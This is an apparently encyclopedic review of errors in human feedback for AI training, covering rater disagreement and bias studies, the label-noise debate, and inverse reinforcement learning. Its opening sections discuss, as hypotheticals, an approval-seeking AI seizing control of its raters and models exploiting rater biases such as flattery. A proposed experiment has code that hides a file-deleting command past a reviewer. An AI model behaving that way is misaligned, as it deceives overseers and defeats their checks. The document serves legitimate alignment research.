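Wentworth agreed that small errors in a model are fine if they are small everywhere, but argued that human ratings are wildly wrong in some cases, even if they are close to right in most. In one of Wentworth's examples, theme park visitors spend 95% of their time in queues, but the queues make up only about 30% of what they remember. A system trained on remembered enjoyment would give too little weight to the queues. This error is mild, but asking more visitors would not remove it.

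Tyre also suggested that a trillion varied examples of happy and unhappy situations might pin down the concept of happiness in every respect that matters. Wentworth thought that an AI would probably learn something like the human concept even without labels, because it is useful for understanding people. It was harder to say whether that concept would drive the AI's behaviour. The AI could also have a separate concept of what raters approve of. Whenever the two concepts would lead to different actions during training, acting on the concept of approval earns more reward. Wentworth therefore expected training to produce an AI that pursues approval even though it has learned what happiness is.

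This makes item 20 weaker than it first looks. Wentworth pointed out that the item could be true even if developers could train an AI on labelled examples of happiness, ask it for more happiness, and get it. The item only covers what happens if the AI optimises hard for the labels. Wentworth even thought that an AI aimed at the real concept might turn out all right.

Tyre's best objection was that early in training, before a model has a detailed theory of its raters, it may learn simple aversions, such as one to hurting people. These could persist. For this to keep people safe, the model must generalise from "don't stab people" and "don't shoot people" to "don't harm people", but not as far as "don't do what the raters would mark down".

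Wentworth replied with a scenario in which the AI trains in a simulation and gets bad marks for seizing control of simulated raters. If the AI understands its training, it may reason that the real raters are watching and will object. In the real world, the same reasoning would lead it to seize control, because nobody would be left to give a bad mark. The scenario is coherent, but it assumes that training has already replaced the simple aversion to seizing control with reasoning about raters. Tyre had asked whether it would, and neither of them had evidence about which would develop first in a real system.

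### The dispute over mislabelled images

Zack M. Davis's *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024) brought the label-noise experiments into the argument through a fictional debate between the hopeful Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Doomimir argues that people will sometimes approve of actions that only look good, so training will favour an AI that models its raters. Simplicia finds this plausible as philosophy but cites experiments by Rolnick and colleagues, in which networks learned to read digits despite 20 noisy labels for every clean one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't lead to "a small performance reduction, rather than … death". They are interrupted, and Doomimir never answers.

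One commenter took Simplicia's side, pointing out that the networks had performed well even when errors were skewed towards easily confused digits. Wentworth, who argued Doomimir's side, drew the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. The researchers had always kept the correct label at least as common as any wrong one, and when one wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped from nearly 90% to about 50%.

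Wentworth's explanation was that a network learns how often each label occurs for a given kind of image. Suppose 20% of the 1s in the training data are labelled "7". The network will then give "7" a probability of about 20% for an image of a 1. The test counts only the most probable answer, which is still "1", so the wrong labels don't affect the score. If "1" and "7" are equally common labels for these images, the network picks the right one about half the time. If "7" is more common, accuracy on these images should fall to almost zero.

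The other commenter objected that this was not enough to confirm item 20. Calling 1s "7" in 40% of cases is also an error with a short description, and if networks copied such errors, performance should have suffered well before the tie, but it hardly did. The commenter added that a network's output labels have no meaning of their own. If most people who see a 1 press the button marked "7", a network that does the same has learned exactly what they showed it.

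Wentworth has the better argument on the first point. A network could reproduce the 40% error in its probabilities, and a test that counts only the top answer would miss it. Chatbots usually choose their words by sampling from their probabilities, so a chatbot that imitated answers with a 40% error could repeat the error in 40% of its replies. The point about output labels is correct for digits, where swapping two labels harms nobody. It doesn't apply to human feedback, because training makes the policy produce more of whatever people approve, whether or not it is good.

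The commenter's next reply did expose a gap in Wentworth's account. If networks simply learned the label frequencies and gave the most common label, accuracy should stay flat until a wrong label became as common as the correct one. But in some of the experiments, accuracy fell steadily while the correct label was still the most common. Even the share of images with the right answer among the network's top five guesses fell, which the account did not predict.

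Another comment suggested that the networks had too little data to average out the noise, which fits Rolnick's results on clean data and batch size. The gradual decline therefore seems to come from random errors in a finite dataset, and the drop at the tie seems to come from a change in which label is most common. Wentworth's account still holds, but it needs to include the effect of these random errors.

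The two sides ended up closer than their opening comments suggest. Wentworth thought the experiment had little relevance either way. The other commenter had narrowed the original claim to "systematic errors are not an *obvious* lethality", and expected labelling mistakes to make some things go meaningfully wrong. They disagreed about experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one, which resemble human feedback more closely than mislabelled digits do.

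### Which premises survive

Even systematic errors would be harmless if, for every possible output, most raters gave the correct verdict. Every good output would then have an approval rate above 50%, and every bad one a rate below 50%. A system that predicted these rates exactly and picked the output with the highest rate would pick a good output, if there was one, however many outputs it considered. But if even one bad output had a higher approval rate than every good one, the system could pick it instead.

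The image experiments didn't test that condition, because the researchers made it true by keeping the correct label at least as common as any other. It is probably false for human feedback. The discussion under Davis's dialogue produced several plausible cases in which most raters could make the same mistake. Raters may share a popular misconception that a language model could have corrected from the expert papers it has read. They may reward detailed citations that nobody has time to check. They usually judge advice as soon as they read it, so they can't take into account harms that appear years later.

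The premise that raters make systematic errors therefore holds, though how common these errors are has to be measured. The claim that the best predictor of their ratings will reproduce the errors is true almost by definition, as long as the learner can detect what triggers them.

The premise about training is more doubtful. The image experiments support it when errors are frequent, because the networks largely followed the most common label. If a pattern is rare, a network may miss it or memorise the individual examples. If the trigger never occurs in training, as with the video that offers money, the labels don't determine what the network will do. Item 20 describes a perfect learner, and a real one can learn the labels imperfectly in ways that happen to be safer.

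Image classifiers can't be used to test the premise about search, because they don't choose which images they see. A policy chooses its outputs, and it can move towards errors that were rare in the training data. Evidence for this has to come from systems trained against a reward. The last premise, that some overrated outputs are catastrophic, depends mainly on what the system can do. It is false for a model that summarises Reddit posts, but much harder to dismiss for a system that could take control of its own raters.

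### An experiment that would separate the two views

The two sides disagree about what a network learns from a teacher whose mistakes have a common cause. To test this, researchers would need a teacher known to misjudge certain kinds of cases and a ground truth more reliable than that teacher's labels. Repeating the digit experiment with a wrong label in the majority would settle little, because both sides expect the network to follow the majority.

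For example, the teacher could be a program that reviews code but reads only the first 50 lines. Of 10,000 training programs, 4,000 contain a bug. In 1,000 of these, the only bug is an arithmetic slip after line 50, so the teacher approves them all. A second group of models would train on the same programs, but with a teacher that wrongly approves 1,000 of the 4,000 faulty programs at random. This teacher would still reject 75% of faulty programs of every kind, so the second group should learn to reject programs with late bugs.

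The informative test uses a fault that never appeared late in the training programs, such as a command after line 50 that deletes the user's files. The teacher rejected this command whenever it came early. A model that predicts the teacher's verdicts will approve a program with the late command, because it has learned that the teacher stops reading before that point. A model that applies the teacher's standards to the whole program will reject it, even if the model has learned to accept late arithmetic errors.

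Researchers could repeat the test with models of increasing size. If Wentworth is right, larger models should approve the hidden command more often, since they are better at inferring what the teacher misses. If Simplicia is right, the errors should stay confined to arithmetic slips or decrease as the models improve. They could then use each trained model as a reward model, train a policy to write programs that score well on it, and count how many programs have something harmful hidden after line 50. Running the two stages separately would show whether a bad result came from what the model had learned or from how strongly the policy was optimized against it.

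## How often human teachers err and disagree

The code reviewer in that experiment is a convenient teacher because the researchers know exactly what it misses. Nobody knows this about human raters, so most studies measure how often two raters choose the same output. Raters choosing at random between two outputs would agree 50% of the time.

The roughly 40 contractors who labelled data for InstructGPT agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues had chosen them with a screening test, but a second group that took no test agreed slightly more often, on 77.3%. In the Reddit summarisation project, Stiennon and colleagues found 72% agreement among the labellers and 73% among the researchers, so knowing the task well doesn't remove the disagreement. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), people picked the best of four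 texts. The researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers only 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another.

Later datasets give similar figures. Agreement averaged 67% in *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, and ranged from 60% to 74% across 11 task types. In *RMB* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, student raters agreed 70% of the time about which reply was more helpful and 86% of the time about harmlessness.

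### What an agreement rate mixes together

Suppose two raters each get a share p of comparisons wrong, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens at the rate

$$(1-p)^2 + p^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$$

By this formula, an agreement rate of 72.6% implies that each rater is wrong about 16% of the time. But other combinations of ties and errors would produce about the same rate. For example, the two outputs might be equally good in 44% of pairs, so that raters choose at random, and raters might err on 5% of the remaining pairs. In that case, fewer than 3% of the labels would be wrong.

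Near-ties seem to be common. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), people compared research ideas and could declare a tie. Two people gave the same verdict only 44% of the time, but they preferred opposite ideas in 10% of cases. In most disagreements, one person had a preference and the other saw no difference.

High agreement doesn't show that raters are right. Anna misclicks on 10% of pairs, and Ben, who always picks the longer summary, is also wrong on 10%. Two raters like Anna would agree on 82% of pairs, while two like Ben would agree on all of them. A manager who kept the raters who agreed more often would keep the two like Ben. Missing knowledge can also lead raters to agree on the wrong answer, because two people who can't follow either of two proofs may both prefer the one that reads better.

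Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks whether a gold or silver necklace is a better gift. One reply discusses the considerations in 356 words, and the other is 53 words long. A rater who wants a thorough answer and a rater who wants a quick one will disagree, though both are reporting their preferences correctly.

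Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets in which several raters compared each pair of replies. Preferences diverged in 39% of the pairs in the first dataset and 24% in the second. The researchers read samples of these pairs to look for causes, and often found more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second, and an unclear request in about a fifth. Factual mistakes and other faults in the replies played a part in 14% in the first and 24% in the second. Some raters may have missed these faults or thought them unimportant.

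Differences in taste can still distort a reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models trained in the usual way predicted about as strong a preference for pairs of responses that divided people as for pairs they agreed on. A policy trained against such a model would learn to serve one group's taste as if everyone shared it.

### Comparing raters with a better standard

Measuring errors requires a standard more reliable than another rater. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) counts a preference as noisy if it conflicts with the ground truth, such as an expert's judgement. It cites a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues for the claim that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy. These figures appear to be rates of disagreement. The human judges in Zheng's study agreed with one another 81%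 of the time excluding ties and 63% including them, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. Some of those disagreements will have been near-ties or differences in taste, so the share of wrong labels could be much lower.

Trained raters with detailed guidelines can do well. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports on an in-house team that scored chatbot replies on several qualities. A more expert team rescored a random 210 of the replies, and the first team's scores matched theirs 91% of the time on average. This figure probably overstates the raters' reliability somewhat, because most replies received similar scores, which makes agreement easier.

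In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) checked the labels in Anthropic-HH, a widely used public collection of people's comparisons of chatbot replies, against eight highly ranked reward models. None of the eight agreed with the human label in 7.1% of pairs, and only one to three agreed in another 18.7%. The total, about 26%, isn't the error rate of the human labels, because reward models also make mistakes and may make the same ones.

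To find out why the labels were doubtful, three people judged 160 of the pairs again and explained their choices. Unlike the original labellers, they could say that both replies were good or that both were bad. Yeh and colleagues then sorted the problem cases by cause:

| Cause | All eight models and most re-raters rejected the label | Most re-raters called both replies bad | Re-raters disagreed with each other |
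|---|---|---|---|
| Clear labelling mistake | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question with a subjective answer | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Different criteria for a good reply | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Same criteria, different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful suggestions in both replies | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both | 9% | 36% | 4% |

Some labels were plainly mistakes. For example, when a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the labeller preferred a reply that proposed asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys. Only 7.1% of the labels were rejected by all eight models, so if 64% of those are clear mistakes, they make up about 4.5% of the dataset. There are probably more mistakes among the labels that at least one model accepted. The estimate is rough because it comes from at most 40 pairs.

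The middle column shows a problem that more careful labellers could not have solved. If both replies give harmful advice, the label records only which one is less bad, so the reward model can't learn from it that both should score badly.

### Asking the same person twice

When the same person answers a question twice, their knowledge and values mostly stay the same, so changed answers come largely from slips, near-ties and unstable opinions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two replies to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, only one of which drew on stored facts about them. Ten participants judged 75 of the pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where their first preference had been strong and 59% where it had been slight. The sample is small, but participants agreed with their own earlier choices no more often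 than different InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment on moral judgement. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices within and across sessions over up to two weeks. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, answers to the same choice changed 6% to 20% of the time on average. People changed their answers less often when seven of the eight facts favoured one patient than when the facts were split evenly.

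Some participants came to rely on fewer facts over time, while others changed their answers without any clear pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that a change caused by tiredness should not affect what an AI learns, but a change that follows reflection perhaps should. The choices alone are often not enough to tell which it was.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for repeated items in existing data. On different occasions, one person had scored the same exchange at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In it, a user wrote "Hello" and the chatbot greeted them back. They examined 44 cases like this, in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real opinion in 57% of the cases, and in 32% formed one on the spot from whatever considerations came to mind.

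Some of these changes may depend on wording, though they look like random error. In a second dataset, people rated how harmful requests were, and 17% of the paired ratings for requests with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different technical language. If technical language generally lowers harm ratings, a reward model could learn to treat dangerous requests as harmless when they sound technical.

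Less consistent raters also rated requests as less harmful, by 13 points on average. Excluding the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues see this as evidence that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness. Random answering could explain part of the difference. Someone who answers at random averages about 50, which lowers the mean for a seriously harmful request that deserves 90, and adding more raters of the same kind won't correct it.

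People's answers also depend on how researchers ask the question. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports that people's separate ratings of two replies conflicted with their direct ranking of the same replies in 60% of comparisons. At least one of the two methods must often measure people's preferences inaccurately, but the conflict doesn't show which one.

### Biases that raters share

Biases do the most damage when many raters share them. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two such biases among the common errors in preference data: longer answers look more helpful, and people prefer fluent wrong answers.

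In the Reddit project, human evaluators had only a modest bias towards longer summaries. When an improvement shortened a summary, they chose the improved version eight percentage points less often than usual. Individuals vary widely around this average, as the disagreements over length in Zhang's datasets show.

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write replies of varying assertiveness. Assertiveness skewed how many factual errors raters reported, so it affected their view of the facts as well as their taste in style. Raters also gave too little weight to factual accuracy in their overall preference scores. They may favour agreement too. In a 2023 study of the same Anthropic data, Sharma and colleagues found that matching the user's stated beliefs was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. A model can learn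 to please raters by exploiting these tendencies.

Raters may also leave part of a reply unread. de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of replies so that raters had to move the mouse over the words to read them. The 300 raters rarely skipped words near the start of a reply but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the reply they rejected.

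The raters' choices matched the original labels 59% of the time. Raters who agreed had read about the same share of the words as raters who disagreed (58% and 57%). De Langis and colleagues take this as a sign that skimming doesn't necessarily make labels worse. But raters who all skip the ends of replies will also agree about a reply whose only serious fault is in its last sentence. Measuring agreement wouldn't reveal that error, so a test that deliberately put faults at the end would be more informative.

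### Reward as praise and advice

The raters discussed so far judged finished outputs. Other teachers give an agent feedback as it learns, and they don't always use that feedback as the algorithm's designers expect. In experiments in the 2000s, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had people teach a simulated robot to bake a cake by giving it positive and negative rewards. The learning algorithm treated each reward as a judgment of what the robot had just done.

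Many participants also used rewards as advice about what to do next. For instance, they rewarded the bowl on the shelf before the robot had picked it up. They also gave more praise than criticism, seemingly in part to encourage the robot. An algorithm that treats advice as feedback on past actions will credit whatever the robot did last, and this error recurs whenever a useful object is nearby. Thomaz and Breazeal then gave people a separate way to direct the robot's attention, and the robot learned faster.

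James MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) found another mismatch. People's feedback on an action depended on how well the agent had been doing, so the same behaviour earned more praise from a teacher who saw it as an improvement. The researchers proposed that feedback resembles what reinforcement learning calls the *advantage* of an action:

$$\text{advantage} = \text{value of this action} - \text{average value of what the current policy would do}$$

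A teacher who judges actions against the agent's usual behaviour will score the same action differently as the agent improves. Suppose fetching a ball slowly is worth 4 points. The teacher gives it +2 when the agent's usual behaviour is worth 2, but −2 once the usual behaviour is worth 6. The teacher has made no error, but the scores are contradictory if an algorithm treats them as fixed rewards. Such an algorithm may also unlearn good behaviour when the teacher stops praising what the agent now does routinely. MacGlashan and colleagues designed an algorithm, COACH, that instead treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

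### Simulated teachers

Researchers can't easily vary how often people make mistakes, so they also build artificial teachers. B-Pref, a benchmark that Kimin Lee and colleagues published in 2021, tests learning from comparisons on simulated robots. The program knows the true reward for each clip and departs from it in one of five ways, which Gao and colleagues summarise:

| Teacher | How it answers | What this does to the labels |
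|---|---|---|
| Random | Chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula | Errors fall mostly on close pairs |
| Mistaken | Reverses a fixed share of correct answers | Errors fall on clear pairs as often as close ones |
| Short-sighted | Judges by the last part of each clip | Errors recur when something important happens early |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if both clips are bad | Labels are scarce while the robot is still performing badly |
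| Indifferent | Calls similar clips equal | Near-ties no longer produce arbitrary choices |

Lee and colleagues found that reversing 10% of the labels substantially lowered the robots' performance. Extra labels might have made up for this, but these tests used a fixed number. The skipping and indifferent teachers give no reversed labels, so any harm they do must come from missing information. The short-sighted teacher is the only one with a clear systematic error. It could, for example, prefer a robot that falls and gets up at the last moment to one that walks steadily and stumbles at the end.

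Gao and colleagues dropped the short-sighted teacher from their experiments with text because readers don't usually judge a text by its last part. Reading data from de Langis and colleagues suggest that a realistic short-sighted teacher would judge a reply by its beginning.

Gao and colleagues used three teachers: one reversed labels at random, one followed the Bradley–Terry formula, and one added independent noise to each reply's score. At the same error rate, all three did similar harm to a language model trained by DPO. Below an error rate of 30%, raising the error rate by ten percentage points lowered the win rate against the starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Gao and colleagues conclude that the amount of noise matters more than its type. But none of their teachers preferred an irrelevant feature, such as length, so the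 result is little evidence about raters like Ben.

### Raters who use the same chatbot

In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors had lost their jobs for using AI in work meant to improve OpenAI's models (Cox, 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*). The contractors' work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's replies, and some of OpenAI's projects involve more than 10,000 people. One contractor told Cox that colleagues used AI "all the time". Another admitted doing so and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which employs some of the contractors, said that its contracts forbid the practice and that it removes anyone it catches. The report gives no reliable estimate of how many labels are affected.

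If three raters each err on 10% of comparisons, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. If all three follow the same chatbot, and it errs on 10%, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, and the dataset would appear to have three opinions on each pair when it has one. The chatbot's mistakes are also likely to have common causes, such as a bias toward a certain style.

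Checking raters by how often they agree could make those who copy a language model's verdicts look unusually reliable. In *Distill, Debate, Discover*, two language models from different companies gave exactly the same verdict 82% of the time, compared with 44% for two people. But *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found that automatic judges chose the personalised reply much more often than users did, and that a language model asked directly predicted users' clear preferences only 60% of the time.

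Cox also spoke to someone who had rated outputs for various AI companies, either choosing at random or deliberately picking the worst one. This person doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. That is probably right for a few scattered saboteurs. If 2% of labels come from people who always choose the worse output, the flip rate rises by about two percentage points, and a modest amount of extra data compensates. But when honest raters rely on a chatbot, their colleagues' labels may not correct its errors if those colleagues use it too.

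## Inferring what a mistaken teacher wants

If a rater never checks facts, designers can learn something about style from the rater's choice between two summaries, but nothing about accuracy. The meaning of feedback therefore depends on how the teacher errs. Designers who know enough about these errors can sometimes work out what the teacher wants even from wrong answers, but if they misjudge the errors, they can misinterpret good answers too.

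Much of the research on this comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers the reward people seem to be pursuing from what they do. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Google researchers inferred from 110 million trips how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance and hills, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16% to 24%. To infer preferences from trips, such a method has to assume something about how preferences lead to choices.

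### The Boltzmann-rational teacher

The usual assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. A *Boltzmann-rational* teacher chooses option i with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\beta R(i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta R(j)}}$$

Here R(i) is the option's value to the teacher, and β says how strongly differences in value affect the choice. A teacher with β = 0 chooses at random, and one with a very large β almost always picks the best option. With only two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula with the gap in value multiplied by β:

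| β | Picks the better option at a gap of 1 | Picks the better option at a gap of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% |
| 4 | 98% | 99.9994% |

Researchers call β the teacher's rationality, but a low β can equally come from tiredness, haste or a confusing screen. The probability of each choice depends only on β multiplied by the values, so doubling every value and halving β changes nothing, and one teacher's choices can't be used to estimate β and the values separately. This doesn't affect how outputs are ranked, but it matters in RLHF, where the size of the rewards determines how much they count against the KL penalty.

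### What mistakes reveal

A perfect teacher is not always the best one to learn from. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, give the example of a teacher who always picks A over B. The learner finds out that A is better, but not whether it is slightly better or much better. A teacher who sometimes picks B gives away more, because the Boltzmann formula turns the frequency of mistakes into a distance:

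$$R(A) - R(B) = \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

If a teacher with β = 1 picks A 60% of the time, the gap is 0.4. If the teacher picks A 95% of the time, it is 2.9.

Estimating a gap of 3 to within about 0.5 takes roughly 90 independent answers from a teacher with β = 1. It takes roughly 40,000 from a teacher with β = 4, who errs on such a pair about once in 160,000 answers. The formula implies that the best teacher for measuring a given gap gets that pair wrong about 8% of the time. A teacher who errs less often makes too few mistakes to estimate the gap efficiently, while the choices of one who errs much more often depend too little on value.

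Barnett and colleagues built an algorithm that chooses which teacher to ask, and tested it on simulated restaurant recommendations. The 21 teachers, whose rationality β was between 0 and 4, compared restaurants by cleanliness, spiciness and whether they catered for vegans. The algorithm first asked the most rational teachers to learn which features were good, then asked less rational ones to learn how good each feature was. After 100 questions, its estimates were more accurate than those from always asking the most rational teacher.

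Barnett and colleagues also proved that the learner's beliefs converge on the true values if the questions are random and every teacher has a positive, finite β. On average, each answer is evidence for the true values over any wrong set that predicts different choices. The beliefs don't converge on the true values with a perfect teacher, because two sets of values that rank all the options alike predict the same choices. If the restaurants vary enough, a perfect teacher's answers can still reveal how much spice makes up for a dirty kitchen, but not the overall scale of the values. The proof assumes that the teachers share the same values, that their errors follow the formula the learner uses, and that the learner knows each teacher's β.

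Systematic errors can be informative too. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated drivers who differed in how much they cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged into traffic in much the same way, so their driving revealed almost nothing about their preferences. Of the drivers who planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed left the road to overtake and the others merged. Watching them removed half of the learner's uncertainty. This only works if the learner knows that the drivers are short-sighted; otherwise, it may conclude that some of them prefer to drive off the road.

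### Three explanations of the same choices

Designers might hope to learn the teacher's biases from behaviour as well. In a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, Paul Christiano imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem, which Christiano thought was wide open, is to work out from this table, even roughly, what the person wants.

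Predicting a person's behaviour more accurately isn't enough to infer what they want, because a perfect model of a person reproduces their mistakes. An AI that is supposed to make better decisions than people do has to know which parts of their behaviour to discard. The model of human error supplies this information, so Christiano argued that it is the main part of the problem.

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, made the difficulty precise. They describe a person as a goal plus a *planner*, which is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases. They then showed that any behaviour fits many such pairs. Ben, the rater who always chooses the longer summary, is a convenient example:

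| Ben's goal | Ben's planner | What an AI should write for Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Long summaries | Picks what he wants most | Long summaries |
| Short summaries | Picks what he wants least | Short summaries |
| No preference | Picks the longer one whatever his goal is | Anything |

All three pairs predict every choice Ben makes. So does the explanation most people would give, that Ben wants good summaries and takes length as a sign of quality. Showing him more summaries won't show which explanation is right, because the pairs predict the same choices on those too. Asking him doesn't settle it either, because his answers are also behaviour. If Ben says he wants accuracy, that answer could also have come from a planner that always does the opposite of what serves his goal.

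Two of the pairs look contrived, and scientists normally prefer simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose a program contains Ben's real goal and real planner. With a few more lines, it can compute what Ben does and define his goal as doing exactly that. So the first pair in the table is at most slightly more complex than the true pair, and the same method produces the third. Reversing the goal takes only two minus signs, one on the goal and one on the planner. Preferring short programs therefore doesn't let us distinguish what Ben wants from its exact opposite.

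They also argue that the true pair is probably much more complex than the contrived ones, so preferring simplicity would favour the wrong answer. A true account of human biases has to include many details, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is a conjecture, and the result about reversed goals doesn't depend on it.

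### Whether modest assumptions are enough

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong take this as evidence that people share assumptions about one another that don't come from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions, together with sufficient data, would be enough to infer what someone wants.

In Ben's case, weak assumptions rule out only the absurd explanations of his votes. If people usually choose better than chance by their own standards, Ben doesn't want short summaries. If raters care about something in the summaries, he isn't indifferent. He could still either like long summaries or want good ones and misjudge them. Telling this taste from this bias requires assumptions that are much more open to dispute. For example, the designers could point out the errors in a long summary and see whether Ben changes his vote, but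 they would have to assume that his second judgement is closer to his real goal than his first. That may be false if he changes his vote to please them.

Attempts to learn biases from data have had mixed results. Rohin Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn them from demonstrations on many similar tasks, and concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge of the bias, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022). *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports more success with language models as the decision-makers. Estimating their preferences and decision errors together predicted new choices better than estimating preferences alone, which is evidence that the errors have a regular structure. However, Mindermann and Armstrong's contrived pairs predict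 choices perfectly, so good predictions don't show that the inferred preferences are the real ones.

Another approach is to change the person's situation and watch the response. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider a user who repeatedly picks among several options and learns how often each one succeeds. Suppose two options succeed 80% and 40% of the time, but the user mistakes 10% of successes for failures and 30% of failures for successes. To the user, the options then seem to succeed 78% and 54% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at those rates would behave identically, so an AI that observes only the choices can never tell the two users apart.

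Confirmation bias is easier to detect. In the model by Biechy and colleagues, the more a user with this bias believes in an option, the more of its failures they ignore. If the AI makes a favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a sufficiently confident biased user keeps choosing it. The researchers proved that a long enough run of failures identifies the bias in such a user with any desired accuracy. But the test only compares two kinds of user that they specified in advance. A real person might keep choosing a failing option because they like something else about it.

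*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that some ambiguity about what a person wants will always remain, except possibly in very narrow domains. Route planning in Google Maps is a fairly narrow domain. Most drivers want to arrive soon and know roughly how, so a simple model of their errors is good enough. Christiano expected this kind of inference to work for driving between two places but probably not for designing a city, where people's choices are a much less reliable guide to what they want.

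### The cost of a wrong teacher model

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong one does. Hong and colleagues proved two theorems about this, one discouraging and one encouraging. The discouraging one concerns tasks with a continuous range of actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the assumed model, but whose true reward is so far from the inferred one that the squared error is more than half of the largest possible. The proof constructs this human by changing behaviour at exactly the actions that appear in the data, so a real person is unlikely to differ from the model in this way.

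The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming that behaviour responds smoothly to changes in what the person values. Roughly, if caring more about chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, caring even more about chocolate must not make vanilla popular again. The expected error in the inferred reward parameters θ then satisfies

$$E\,\lVert \theta_{\text{inferred}} - \theta_{\text{true}} \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{KL(true behaviour, assumed behaviour)}$$

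where c measures how sharply behaviour depends on the reward, and the KL divergence is an average over the situations the person encounters. Halving the error in the model of the person halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. There are simple navigation problems that violate the smoothness assumption, so designers can't take it for granted.

Hong and colleagues then tested the relationship on ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm that modelled them as near-perfect pilots gave inaccurate estimates of where they were trying to land. As the researchers made the model of the players more realistic, the estimates steadily improved.

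This is encouraging, but the unknown reward was a single number, and the researchers could see how the players erred because they knew where the pad was. With human values, there is no known target to compare behaviour with. Both theorems also assume that perfect knowledge of how people behave would identify the reward, which Mindermann and Armstrong deny. The results therefore show that better models of people help, but not how to get them.

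Modelling people as Boltzmann-rational, the usual choice, can lead a learner to worse conclusions than ignoring their behaviour and keeping its initial guess. Chan and colleagues found this by simulating people with various biases and having a learner treat them all as Boltzmann-rational. In one example, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one is beyond their planning horizon. The learner infers that the small reward is worth nearly as much as the large one.

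In many cases, though, the learner did much better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it had the strength wrong. It also did better when it knew that the person was short-sighted, even if it had the wrong formula for short-sightedness. This suggests that developers may gain more from finding out what kind of mistakes raters make than from measuring them precisely. The evidence comes from simulations, most of them very small.

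### What the teacher knows and believes

Some teachers give wrong feedback because they are mistaken about what happened. In one case, people approved of a robot hand that seemed to grasp a ball but was only hovering. They were right to value grasping, and a learner that accounted for their mistake could have attributed their approval to grasping rather than hovering.

In 2024, Leon Lang and co-authors studied teachers who see only part of an agent's behaviour. They represented a teacher's belief as a probability for each possible sequence of events, and showed in small examples that modelling these beliefs can help a system learn. Nobody could write down all these probabilities for a realistic task, so *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) replaced them with a short list of features. The teacher assigns a value to each feature, and scores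 an output by the features they believe it has.

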